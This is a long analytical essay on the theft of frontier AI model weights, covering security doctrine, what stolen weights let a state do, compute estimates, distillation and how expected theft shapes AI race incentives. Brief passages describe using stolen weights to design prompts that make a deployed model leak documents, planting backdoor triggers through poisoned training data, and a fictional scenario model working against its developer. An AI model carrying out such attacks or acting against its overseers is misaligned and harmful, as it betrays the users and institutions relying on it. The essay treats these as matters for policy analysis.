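Weak security can be a sensible choice even for a company that isn't fatalist, because other people suffer much of the harm. If the developer in the example would bear only a fifth of the damage, the measures would save it $200 million a year, less than they cost. IFP gives this and competition as the two reasons why market forces won't produce enough security. Persuading such a company that theft is preventable won't be enough unless someone also pays for the security or requires it.

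### Two responses to the same intruder

Engineers who follow the assume-breach doctrine expect spies to get in, as fatalists do, but they respond by spending more on security, while fatalists see a reason to spend less.

The limit on outgoing data is a good example of the first approach. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an intruder may get past the guards, the software and the monitoring without being noticed, and they want the limit to keep the weights in the building even then. A fatalist would say that an intruder who gets that far already has the weights, so the limit adds expense and inconvenience without preventing the theft.

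Anthropic took the assume-breach approach in April 2026, when it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made its internal services check one another's identity. An intruder who gets into such a network has fewer accounts worth hijacking and a harder time sending anything out.

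For this work, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Outside estimates in December still put the company at around SL3, so the effort didn't make it safe from state attackers. But it suggests a frontier developer can make substantial changes within a few months and stay in business.

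The contractor incident that Anthropic discovered the same month supports Brundage's point about access. According to The Next Web, the contractors could access the company's models for several weeks, and nobody took any weights. The contractors weren't a foreign intelligence service and may never have tried to take the weights, but a stolen key gave them only answers from the model.

### Whether anyone has used inevitability as an excuse

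If fatalism weakens security, there should be cases in which a developer or official rejected a security measure because they expected the weights to be stolen anyway. There is little public evidence of such cases. In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg cited expected theft to defend publishing weights, but that is a different decision from protecting closed weights badly.

Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite comes closest to fatalism. The announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cited RAND's 2024 judgement about SL5 to help explain why the company would no longer promise to meet some of the higher requirements alone. That judgement is weaker support for making SL4 only a recommendation. The rewrite was not quite fatalistic, because Anthropic argued only that it couldn't do the job alone, and it began its big security effort about two months later.

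An earlier change, made in May 2025, is harder to interpret. Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard for dangerous models no longer covered sophisticated insiders or those working under pressure from a state. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders under state pressure. Anthropic called the revision minor. It did weaken the standard, but that doesn't show that the company thought theft by insiders was inevitable.

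According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, believes that AI companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about the risks. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should make them. Cost and competition could explain that mismatch without any fatalism. Any evidence that executives have rejected security measures as pointless would be in budget meetings that outsiders don't see. Fatalism could plausibly lead companies to neglect security and so make theft more likely, but nobody has yet shown that this is common.

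### False confidence and the cost to careful developers

The fatalist can reply that partial security may be worse than none if it makes a developer overconfident. In the earlier example, a model is worth $20 billion, the rival is three years behind, and theft would add $72 billion of harm. A developer that knows the model has a 70% chance of being stolen won't train it. If the developer pays for security that lowers the chance to 50%, but believes the chance is now 20%, it expects $14.4 billion of harm and trains the model. The true expected harm is $36 billion, so the security programme has led to an expected net loss of $16 billion.

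This is a serious objection to SL5 as drafted, because a company's own security chief would decide whether its sites met the standard. Thiergart and colleagues themselves list this as an open question. Someone under pressure to start a training run is a poor judge of whether the building is ready. But the mistake in the example is the wrong estimate, which the developer could have corrected without giving up the security. One remedy is to have outsiders attack the system and report what they find. IFP's proposal includes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would try to break into important AI systems with the methods a hostile state would use.

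Fatalists also object that security slows careful developers and lets less careful ones overtake them. In 2024, Ladish thought protecting weights was "quite solvable", but guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget and that the research alone might take five years. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that government-style clearances and strict limits on sharing information would slow the AI industry too much. If only one developer adopted all of these measures, it could lose its place at the frontier.

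The task force's answer is to prepare for SL5 now but put it into effect only when a model is dangerous enough to need it. A developer would have the buildings, chips and vetted staff ready, and its researchers would avoid much of the slowdown that SL5 causes, though the developer would still have to pay for construction. The plan also relies on the developer seeing the danger at least six months ahead. If it learns what a model can do only at the end of training, a spy has those six months to copy it.

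## What a thief gains from stolen weights

Most strategies that assume weights will be stolen are worthwhile only if stolen weights are valuable. If a rival would soon have an equally good model anyway, the theft does the developer little harm, and the developer has no strong reason to delay training or ask the government to take over. The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief wants the model for, how many chips it has, and how long it would otherwise have taken to get the same capability.

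### Uses and the chips they need

Hacking is the most immediate use of stolen weights, though states can already do some of it with models they haven't stolen. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models against real organisations, linking about twenty AI models, each with a different job. Anthropic noticed the campaign and published an account of it. With a stolen copy, the attacker could have worked unobserved and without refusals.

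Hacking with an AI model doesn't take many chips. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If a stolen frontier model cost ten times as much to run, $10 million would still pay for a thousand such attacks.

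A frontier model can do harder tasks than earlier models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as a thief would.

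Weapons research needs even less computing power, since a few specialists can share one running copy of the model. The main limits on this research are laboratories, materials and testing, which a thief can't get from a weights file.

A thief can also study the model to attack the people who use the original. With the weights, the thief can calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the answer, and try millions of prompts without the developer seeing them. If an American agency uses the same model to read email, the thief could work out how to word a message that makes the model leak documents. This advantage fades when the developer replaces the model, although some weaknesses may carry over to the next one.

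AI research needs the most computing power, because researchers have to run experiments as well as think of them. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about automated AI research, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of its best AI, 35% for experiments and 20% to generate training data. On that forecast, each chip running AI researchers needs about nine others for experiments and training data.

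The chip counts below are rough guesses, starting from the few dozen chips it takes just to load a model of several terabytes.

| Use | Chips needed | Other limits on the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model's weaknesses | Dozens to hundreds | The developer may replace the model |
| Weapons research | Dozens to hundreds | Laboratories, materials and testing |
| Hacking | Hundreds to thousands | Staff to choose targets and use the access |
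| AI research | Tens of thousands or more | Researchers, data and methods |
| Office work across an economy | Hundreds of thousands or more | Willingness to rely on a foreign model |

### How many copies a state could run

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They think it is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each about three-quarters as powerful as an Nvidia H100.

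*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that each of these chips ran DeepSeek's open-weight model with 120 simultaneous streams of text, at 20 tokens a second per stream. In the estimate below, a "copy" means one such stream, because one loaded set of weights can work on many tasks at once.

| Step | Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Start with DeepSeek | All 105,000 chips run 120 streams each | 12.6 million |
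| Allow for a larger model | The stolen model has 10 trillion parameters, about 15 times DeepSeek's 671 billion, and needs 15 times the work per token | 840,000 |
| Allow for longer tasks | Keeping long documents in memory halves the number of streams | 420,000 |
| Allow for unfamiliar software | The chips run the stolen model half as efficiently as DeepSeek | 210,000 |

The model size is based on Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model*, which describes a model of up to 10 trillion parameters as close to the scale of Anthropic's Mythos. At half a byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would take up five terabytes, which fits Toner's figure of several terabytes for the leading models.

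Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* converts output like this into workers by comparing it with the tokens a person processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. If a person processes five tokens a second for eight hours, a copy that produces 20 a second around the clock does the work of 12 people. At that rate, 210,000 copies equal about 2.5 million workers, at least on tasks the model can do.

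The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Cottier and Bye's range for the site's computing power would put the number of copies between about 93,000 and 370,000. The allowance for longer tasks may be too small, because Huawei's published tests mostly use prompts of a few thousand tokens, while an AI agent working for hours may need to keep track of hundreds of thousands. The allowance for size may be too large, because the stolen model might use a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token than DeepSeek's model does.

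The thief also has to choose between running many copies and running fast ones. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a chip handled 96 streams with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, but only eight with a limit of 15 milliseconds. At that ratio, Horinger could run about 17,500 copies at more than three times the speed.

Even the low end of the range is plenty for hacking. One per cent of Horinger's chips would run about 2,100 copies, equal to some 25,000 people working normal hours. A state with far fewer chips than China could still do serious damage with a stolen model.

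In AI research and the wider economy, the shortage of chips matters much more. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the United States has about seven times China's computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one, so with equally good models the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. A Chinese company that stole the American company's model would therefore do research at roughly half the American company's speed.

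That gap will probably last for some time. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

### What the weights leave out

A thief who steals a model's weights gets a working model but not the ability to make a better one. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND calls that ability a "generative advantage", because a good training method can improve every later model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before it was published would have had no model to use, but could have made each model they trained afterwards much more useful.

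RAND's definition of algorithmic insights covers ways of designing and training a model, improving it after pretraining, and running it. Methods for running a model include harnesses, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A thief who takes the weights but not the harness may get noticeably worse results than the developer.

Training with older methods takes more chips, which is a problem for a country that is short of them. RAND cites a finding that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival using eight-month-old methods needs twice as many chips to train the same model, so stealing the current methods would be like doubling its training chips.

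Stolen weights are useful to more kinds of thief than stolen training methods are, including a small intelligence service that could never train a frontier model. A thief can use a training method only if it also has enough chips, data and engineers. Some methods lose their value within weeks, as other people discover them or find something better.

The two kinds of theft overlap a little. For example, if a developer trained a model on its internal documents, the thief could learn some of the developer's methods by questioning the model.

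Supporting software is a smaller obstacle. Huawei's version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, is a separate, fast-changing codebase with only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). A Chinese thief would have to adapt an American developer's model to this software or write new software. That might take skilled engineers weeks or months, but the stolen model could do some of the programming.

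Experienced staff are harder to replace. Lohn compares the problem to building the machines that make the most advanced chips, which is difficult even with stolen designs. Keeping one running takes decades of experience, most of it unwritten. But companies are now writing down more of their staff's knowledge so that AI agents can use it. A thief who copied those records along with the weights would have a better chance of continuing the developer's work after the stolen model became outdated.

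### Getting the same capability without theft

Chinese companies already get a lot from American models through distillation. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI found that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies got around American restrictions by buying access from grey-market intermediaries. Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

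Distillation saves these companies money as well as time. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining this data.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Only the dates may be wrong. The mistake doesn't cast much doubt on the main finding, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made similar accusations.

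| Route | What the rival gets | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The whole model, free of the developer's control | The means to build the next one |
| Stealing methods | Better models of its own | Extra chips, data and engineers |
| Distillation | Part of a public model's ability | Anything the developer doesn't offer to customers |
| Buying access through an intermediary | A public model's answers | Secrecy, and freedom from filters and bans |
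| Downloading an open-weight model | A complete model, legally and for free | The most recent progress |

Theft would also make distillation easier. The three agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A thief could generate as much unaltered data as its chips allowed and use it to train smaller, cheaper models.

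### How far behind the alternatives are

In April 2026, Lohn said that Chinese models tended to be about half a year behind American ones. In November, Wang put the American lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so other countries can get them too.

The gap in hacking is similar. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model on a combined measure of hacking ability, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

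A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By 1 December the two Astra models had beaten the much better defended Zero Energy. A rival seven months behind in December might manage the first attack but not the second.

The gap may also be growing. *AI*, a newsletter post from late November (Parekh, 2026), describes American moves that month against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, and distillation. Parekh thinks these moves will extend the American lead to nine months, from between three and six.

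### Why an unreleased model is worth more

A thief gains less from stolen weights if it would soon have matched the model on its own. Suppose a state could match a public model seven months after release without stealing it, and would need a month to get a stolen copy running. Stealing the weights on release day would gain it six months. Stealing them three months after release would gain it three months, and stealing them six months after release would gain it nothing.

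Six months of better hacking could still be valuable to an intelligence service, especially just before a war. But a failed theft could expose its spies and lead every American developer to tighten security. A state with only one good chance to steal a model would do better to save that chance for one it couldn't soon get by other means.

An unreleased model is the most obvious one to steal. Suppose a developer finishes a model five months before releasing it, and a state would need another seven months after the release to match it. If the state stole the model on completion and had it running a month later, it would be 11 months ahead of where its own work would have put it. For the first four of those months the model would still be unreleased, so the state would have had no other way to copy its abilities, buy access to it or even test it.

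The true gain may be smaller, because Chinese companies can make progress on their own and may also have unreleased models. It could be much larger if the stolen model speeds up AI research, since the thief could use the extra months to build its own successor. The rule of comparing a model's benefits with the added harm from theft favours holding back most strongly in that case.

### What China wants from American AI

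Lohn thinks the United States and China have different goals, whereas this section has so far assumed that China wants the most capable model it can get. American companies are trying to build the most capable AI whatever it costs, in the hope that it will replace many workers and improve itself. China is trying to get its models used as widely as possible by giving away ones that are good enough for many purposes and cheap to develop. These models undercut American companies and reduce the influence the United States would have as the world's supplier.

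A stolen frontier model is a poor fit for that strategy. If it needs 15 times as much computing power per copy as DeepSeek's model, few of the customers China hopes to reach could afford to run it. China also couldn't give it away without revealing the theft.

The Chinese government may not trust an American model either. It blocks American AI services. Lohn points out that as of April 2026, China had not bought any of the AI chips that Washington had recently allowed it to import. Its leaders worry about depending on technology that a rival could cut off, and about foreign models that reflect their makers' political views or contain hidden triggers. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant such a trigger. Code that leaked from Anthropic contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

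These concerns matter less to an intelligence service than to a ministry that would rely on a model every day. Hackers can run a stolen copy on an isolated network and check whether its attacks work. Lohn describes China's motives for stealing American AI as mixed. China may have little use for most stolen models in its economy but still badly want one that is good at breaking into networks.

### What would change the estimate

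The most important open question is how much a frontier model speeds up AI research. If developers found that their internal models doubled the pace of their work, stealing one would be worth far more than the current gap suggests. If experiments remained the bottleneck, a thief with few chips would gain much less.

Longer delays between finishing a model and releasing it, or an effective crackdown on distillation, would also make theft more valuable. Tighter chip controls would make it harder for China to train its own models, and so increase its reasons to steal, but would also leave it with fewer chips to run what it stole. More Huawei chips, or better software for them, would make a stolen model useful for more than hacking and weapons research.

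Stolen weights would be worth much less if a Chinese model matched the American frontier within weeks, without distillation. The AI Security Institute could measure the gap in hacking ability directly by testing each new open-weight model on Zero Energy. The time until one succeeds would show roughly how long a stolen copy of Astra would have given a thief an advantage in hacking.

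## Whether expected theft makes racing more or less attractive

Racing means speeding up development mainly to get a more capable AI before anyone else does, even if that leaves less time for safety. A country that expects a rival to copy its best model within weeks has less reason to race, because winning would give it sole use of the model for only a short time. Losing would also be less of a threat if it could steal the winner's model. Better security could therefore encourage racing, because the winner would have sole use of its model for longer, which would also make losing a greater threat.

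But expected theft also makes caution harder. Even a developer that is far ahead can't count on having months to test a model, because it may lose its lead at any moment.

### How long the winner has the model to itself

Suppose a country finishes a model *L* months before its rival could build one as good, and let *h* now stand for the monthly rate at which the rival steals it. The chance that the model is still unstolen after *t* months is e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over the whole lead gives the number of months for which the country can expect to have the model to itself:

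(1 − e^(−*hL*)) / *h*

| Monthly theft rate (*h*) | Chance of theft within a year | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 months | 12.0 months | 24.0 months |
| 0.02 | 21% | 5.7 months | 10.7 months | 19.1 months |
| 0.1 | 70% | 4.5 months | 7.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 0.3 | 97% | 2.8 months | 3.2 months | 3.3 months |

The formula assumes that the theft rate never changes, that a stolen copy is fully useful at once, and that the rival would otherwise catch up exactly on schedule. But spies will probably try harder as models become more valuable, and a thief without enough chips will shrink the winner's lead without ending it. The formula also covers only one model, and a fast developer may soon have a better one.

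Expected theft weakens a country's incentive to lengthen its lead more than its incentive to have one. Going from a 12-month lead to a 24-month lead adds 8.4 months of sole possession at the lowest nonzero theft rate, but less than three days at the highest. A country that expects to lose its weights within a few months therefore gains very little by rushing to get further ahead.

Better security in one country can give both countries more reason to race. Suppose that whichever country finishes first would lead by 12 months without theft, and that a month behind hurts as much as a month ahead helps. If each country steals from the other at a rate of 0.3, the winner will be 3.2 months ahead and the loser 3.2 months behind, so the difference between winning and losing is about 6.5 months for each. If the United States then cuts the rate of theft from its own developers to 0.1, an American lead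 would last 7.0 months, and the difference for the United States grows to 10.2 months. The difference grows by the same amount for China, because it would be behind for longer if it lost, so American security gives both countries the same extra reason to race.

China might also respond with force. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became durable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing tends to promote secrecy, so racing and security could also reinforce each other.

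This is still a weak argument for guarding weights badly, because poor security discourages racing only when a country knows its security is poor. In the games that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes, theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Victims often raced as hard as if their leads were safe and learned of the theft only near the end, when it threatened to undo everything they had achieved.

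### Less time to be careful

Suppose a developer with a 12-month lead plans to spend six months of it on safety. The chance that nobody has stolen the model by the end of those six months is 89% at a theft rate of 0.02 per month, 55% at 0.1 and 17% at 0.3. A rival that steals the model can use the copy to move ahead while the developer is still testing, so a developer that expects theft may decide to skip the tests.

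A government may also be tempted to use a model before a rival steals it. An operation such as breaking into the rival's military networks might work only while the rival doesn't have the same model to defend itself. Without theft, the government could wait three months for more testing and lose nothing. At a theft rate of 0.1, there is a 26% chance that the opportunity will be gone by then, and at 0.3 the chance is 59%. Expected theft makes the lead less valuable overall but gives the leader a stronger reason to act quickly.

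Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, predicts a similar effect from any close race. Pressure would lead companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would avoid regulating for fear of falling behind.

### What race models imply

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team does. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

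Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what it expects the others to do. For two teams whose capability also ranges from 0 to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know about capability | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

The model leaves out theft, which would affect several parts of it. If the loser can copy the winner's finished AI, losing is less bad, which is like lower enmity and makes the race safer. If a team steals methods or earlier models during the race, the capability gap narrows, which makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.5. Halving the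 enmity raises it to 1, while halving the lead lowers it to 0.25. If theft halves both, it stays at 0.5.

Teams also learn more about one another by spying. Armstrong and colleagues found that this usually increases the danger, although in the table it reduces the danger when teams have moderate enmity and would otherwise know only their own capability.

A more serious gap is that the model includes only the winner's precautions. After a theft, two teams are running the AI, and the thief may remove its safeguards. If the winner has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and the thief independently has a 70% chance, the chance that both avoid it is 63%. Theft could therefore make the race safer but the period afterwards more dangerous.

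*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model with similarly mixed results. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a stable pause by both states possible in more cases, but when the states are nearly level, each is strongly tempted to race before the other does. Theft would probably both reduce the winner's advantage and bring the states closer to level. Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Stealing the leader's weights would improve that chance.

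The weaker state might become more careful if it could catch up by stealing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Theft would reduce the pressure on the thief to develop unsafely but increase it on the victim. Theft could also make carelessness less risky. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains, and a developer that could replace its losses by stealing would have less to fear from such a setback.

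### When a decisive lead is out of reach

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the likelihood of theft as an argument against racing. They begin with the usual case for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

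Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two of the scores. They lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it no better than mutual restraint. They doubt that the winner could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, partly because developers can't currently stop states from stealing their models and partly because rivals could sabotage the leader. They stress that only the order of the scores matters.

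If racing alone were worth even slightly less than 3, the two countries would face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, but it bases this on the dangers of war, loss of control and damage to democracy, not on theft.

In the revised scores, a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. But if theft undermines the winner's lead, it should also help the loser. If the country left behind could steal enough to raise its score above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. For the United States, this would require American spies to steal from China, which may be harder than stealing from American companies.

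### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, shows one way that theft could intensify a race. In the scenario's 2026, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its main Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese spies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will then tighten its security. They could take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being shut out.

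China waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has already isolated its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and working at about half its pace, mainly because DeepCent has fewer chips.

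In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to stop using it. The company's leaders hesitate because a pause could let DeepCent overtake them. Research is moving so fast that their two-month lead may represent years of ordinary progress, but it leaves very little time to make a dangerous model safe.

In this story, China still fears losing after the theft, so it wants an arms control treaty, but American officials aren't interested. That fear might disappear if stolen weights were enough to catch up with the United States.

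The scenario is not evidence that a theft would have these effects. Kokotajlo and his colleagues based it on forecasts, expert comments and about 25 tabletop exercises, but they chose what happens, and they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. They have also since lengthened their timelines. A later AI Futures scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also includes a theft of Agent-2, but it comes from the same forecasting group and so adds no independent support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the theft in the original scenario as showing how a leak can set off a sprint to copy a model and run it on a larger scale. The scenario shows that this sequence is plausible, but not how likely it is.

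### Anthropic on leading and slowing down

Anthropic wants the United States to stay well ahead of China, and its chief executive wants AI development to slow down. The two aims are compatible if the lead lets the United States slow down without China overtaking it.

In its May 2026 essay, Anthropic proposed extending the American lead to between 12 and 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, restricting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and preventing distillation. The essay doesn't discuss theft of weights, though reducing theft can prolong sole possession more than extending the lead does. At a theft rate of 0.1 per month, doubling a 12-month lead adds 2.1 months of sole possession, while keeping the 12-month lead and cutting the theft rate to 0.02 adds 3.7 months.

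In September, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing down. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November, he outlined legislation and announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He wants the legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

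Even without theft, it would be hard to find enough time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Bauschard, he also says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most, so they could slow down by a year only in the best case. With a theft rate of 0.1 per month, the expected period of sole possession is between 4.5 and 7.0 months. His plan therefore needs better security, a longer lead or slower Chinese progress.

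Critics doubt that a leading company should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also causes others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A rival that could steal Anthropic's weights would speed up even more.

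### The same view of theft, different strategies

People who agree about whether theft is preventable still disagree about whether to race.

| | Press ahead | Slow down or hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Developers or governments can make theft unlikely | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
| A capable state will probably get the weights | Andreessen; Zuckerberg in 2024 | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |

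These placements are approximate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, would hold states back by threatening sabotage. Anthropic's May essay is closer to Aschenbrenner's position than to Amodei's, although it treats other leaks as preventable and does not state whether weight theft is too.

The chance of theft often doesn't determine whether racing is worthwhile. Suppose, as an invented example, that sole possession of a model is worth $10 billion a month, and that a country would get a 12-month lead by racing and no lead if both countries held back. Racing is then worth $107 billion at a monthly theft rate of 0.02 and $32 billion at 0.3, before subtracting the extra harm that racing risks.

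| Extra expected harm from racing | Theft rate 0.02 | Theft rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Race: gains $97 billion | Race: gains $22 billion |
| $60 billion | Race: gains $47 billion | Hold back: racing loses $28 billion |
| $200 billion | Hold back: racing loses $93 billion | Hold back: racing loses $168 billion |

The likelihood of theft changes the decision only for someone who thinks racing is moderately risky. Someone who thinks racing is fairly safe should race even if theft is likely, and someone who thinks it could easily end in catastrophe should hold back even if the weights are secure.

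Whether expected theft discourages racing depends just as much on the value of a lead. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, which would make even a few weeks of sole access extremely valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think domination might require being many steps ahead, in which case a few weeks would achieve little. The thief's computing power also matters. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If that is right, the leader could stay ahead even after its weights were stolen, and theft would do less to discourage racing.

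People also disagree about how well developers could use extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He considers current models an excellent source of such lessons. Someone who thinks safety research still can't make good use of a delay has less reason to slow down, however good the security is.

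The rival's plans can change whether racing is worthwhile. If China will race whatever the United States does, holding back means letting China have the model first. Suppose the United States would lose as much from this as it would gain from having the model first. Racing is then worth about $65 billion at the higher theft rate, which is enough to justify $60 billion of extra expected harm. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited research that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to human-level AI, and warned that an American race could start one. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive later announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large Chinese company is racing, but not that China's government would refuse to slow down if the United States did.
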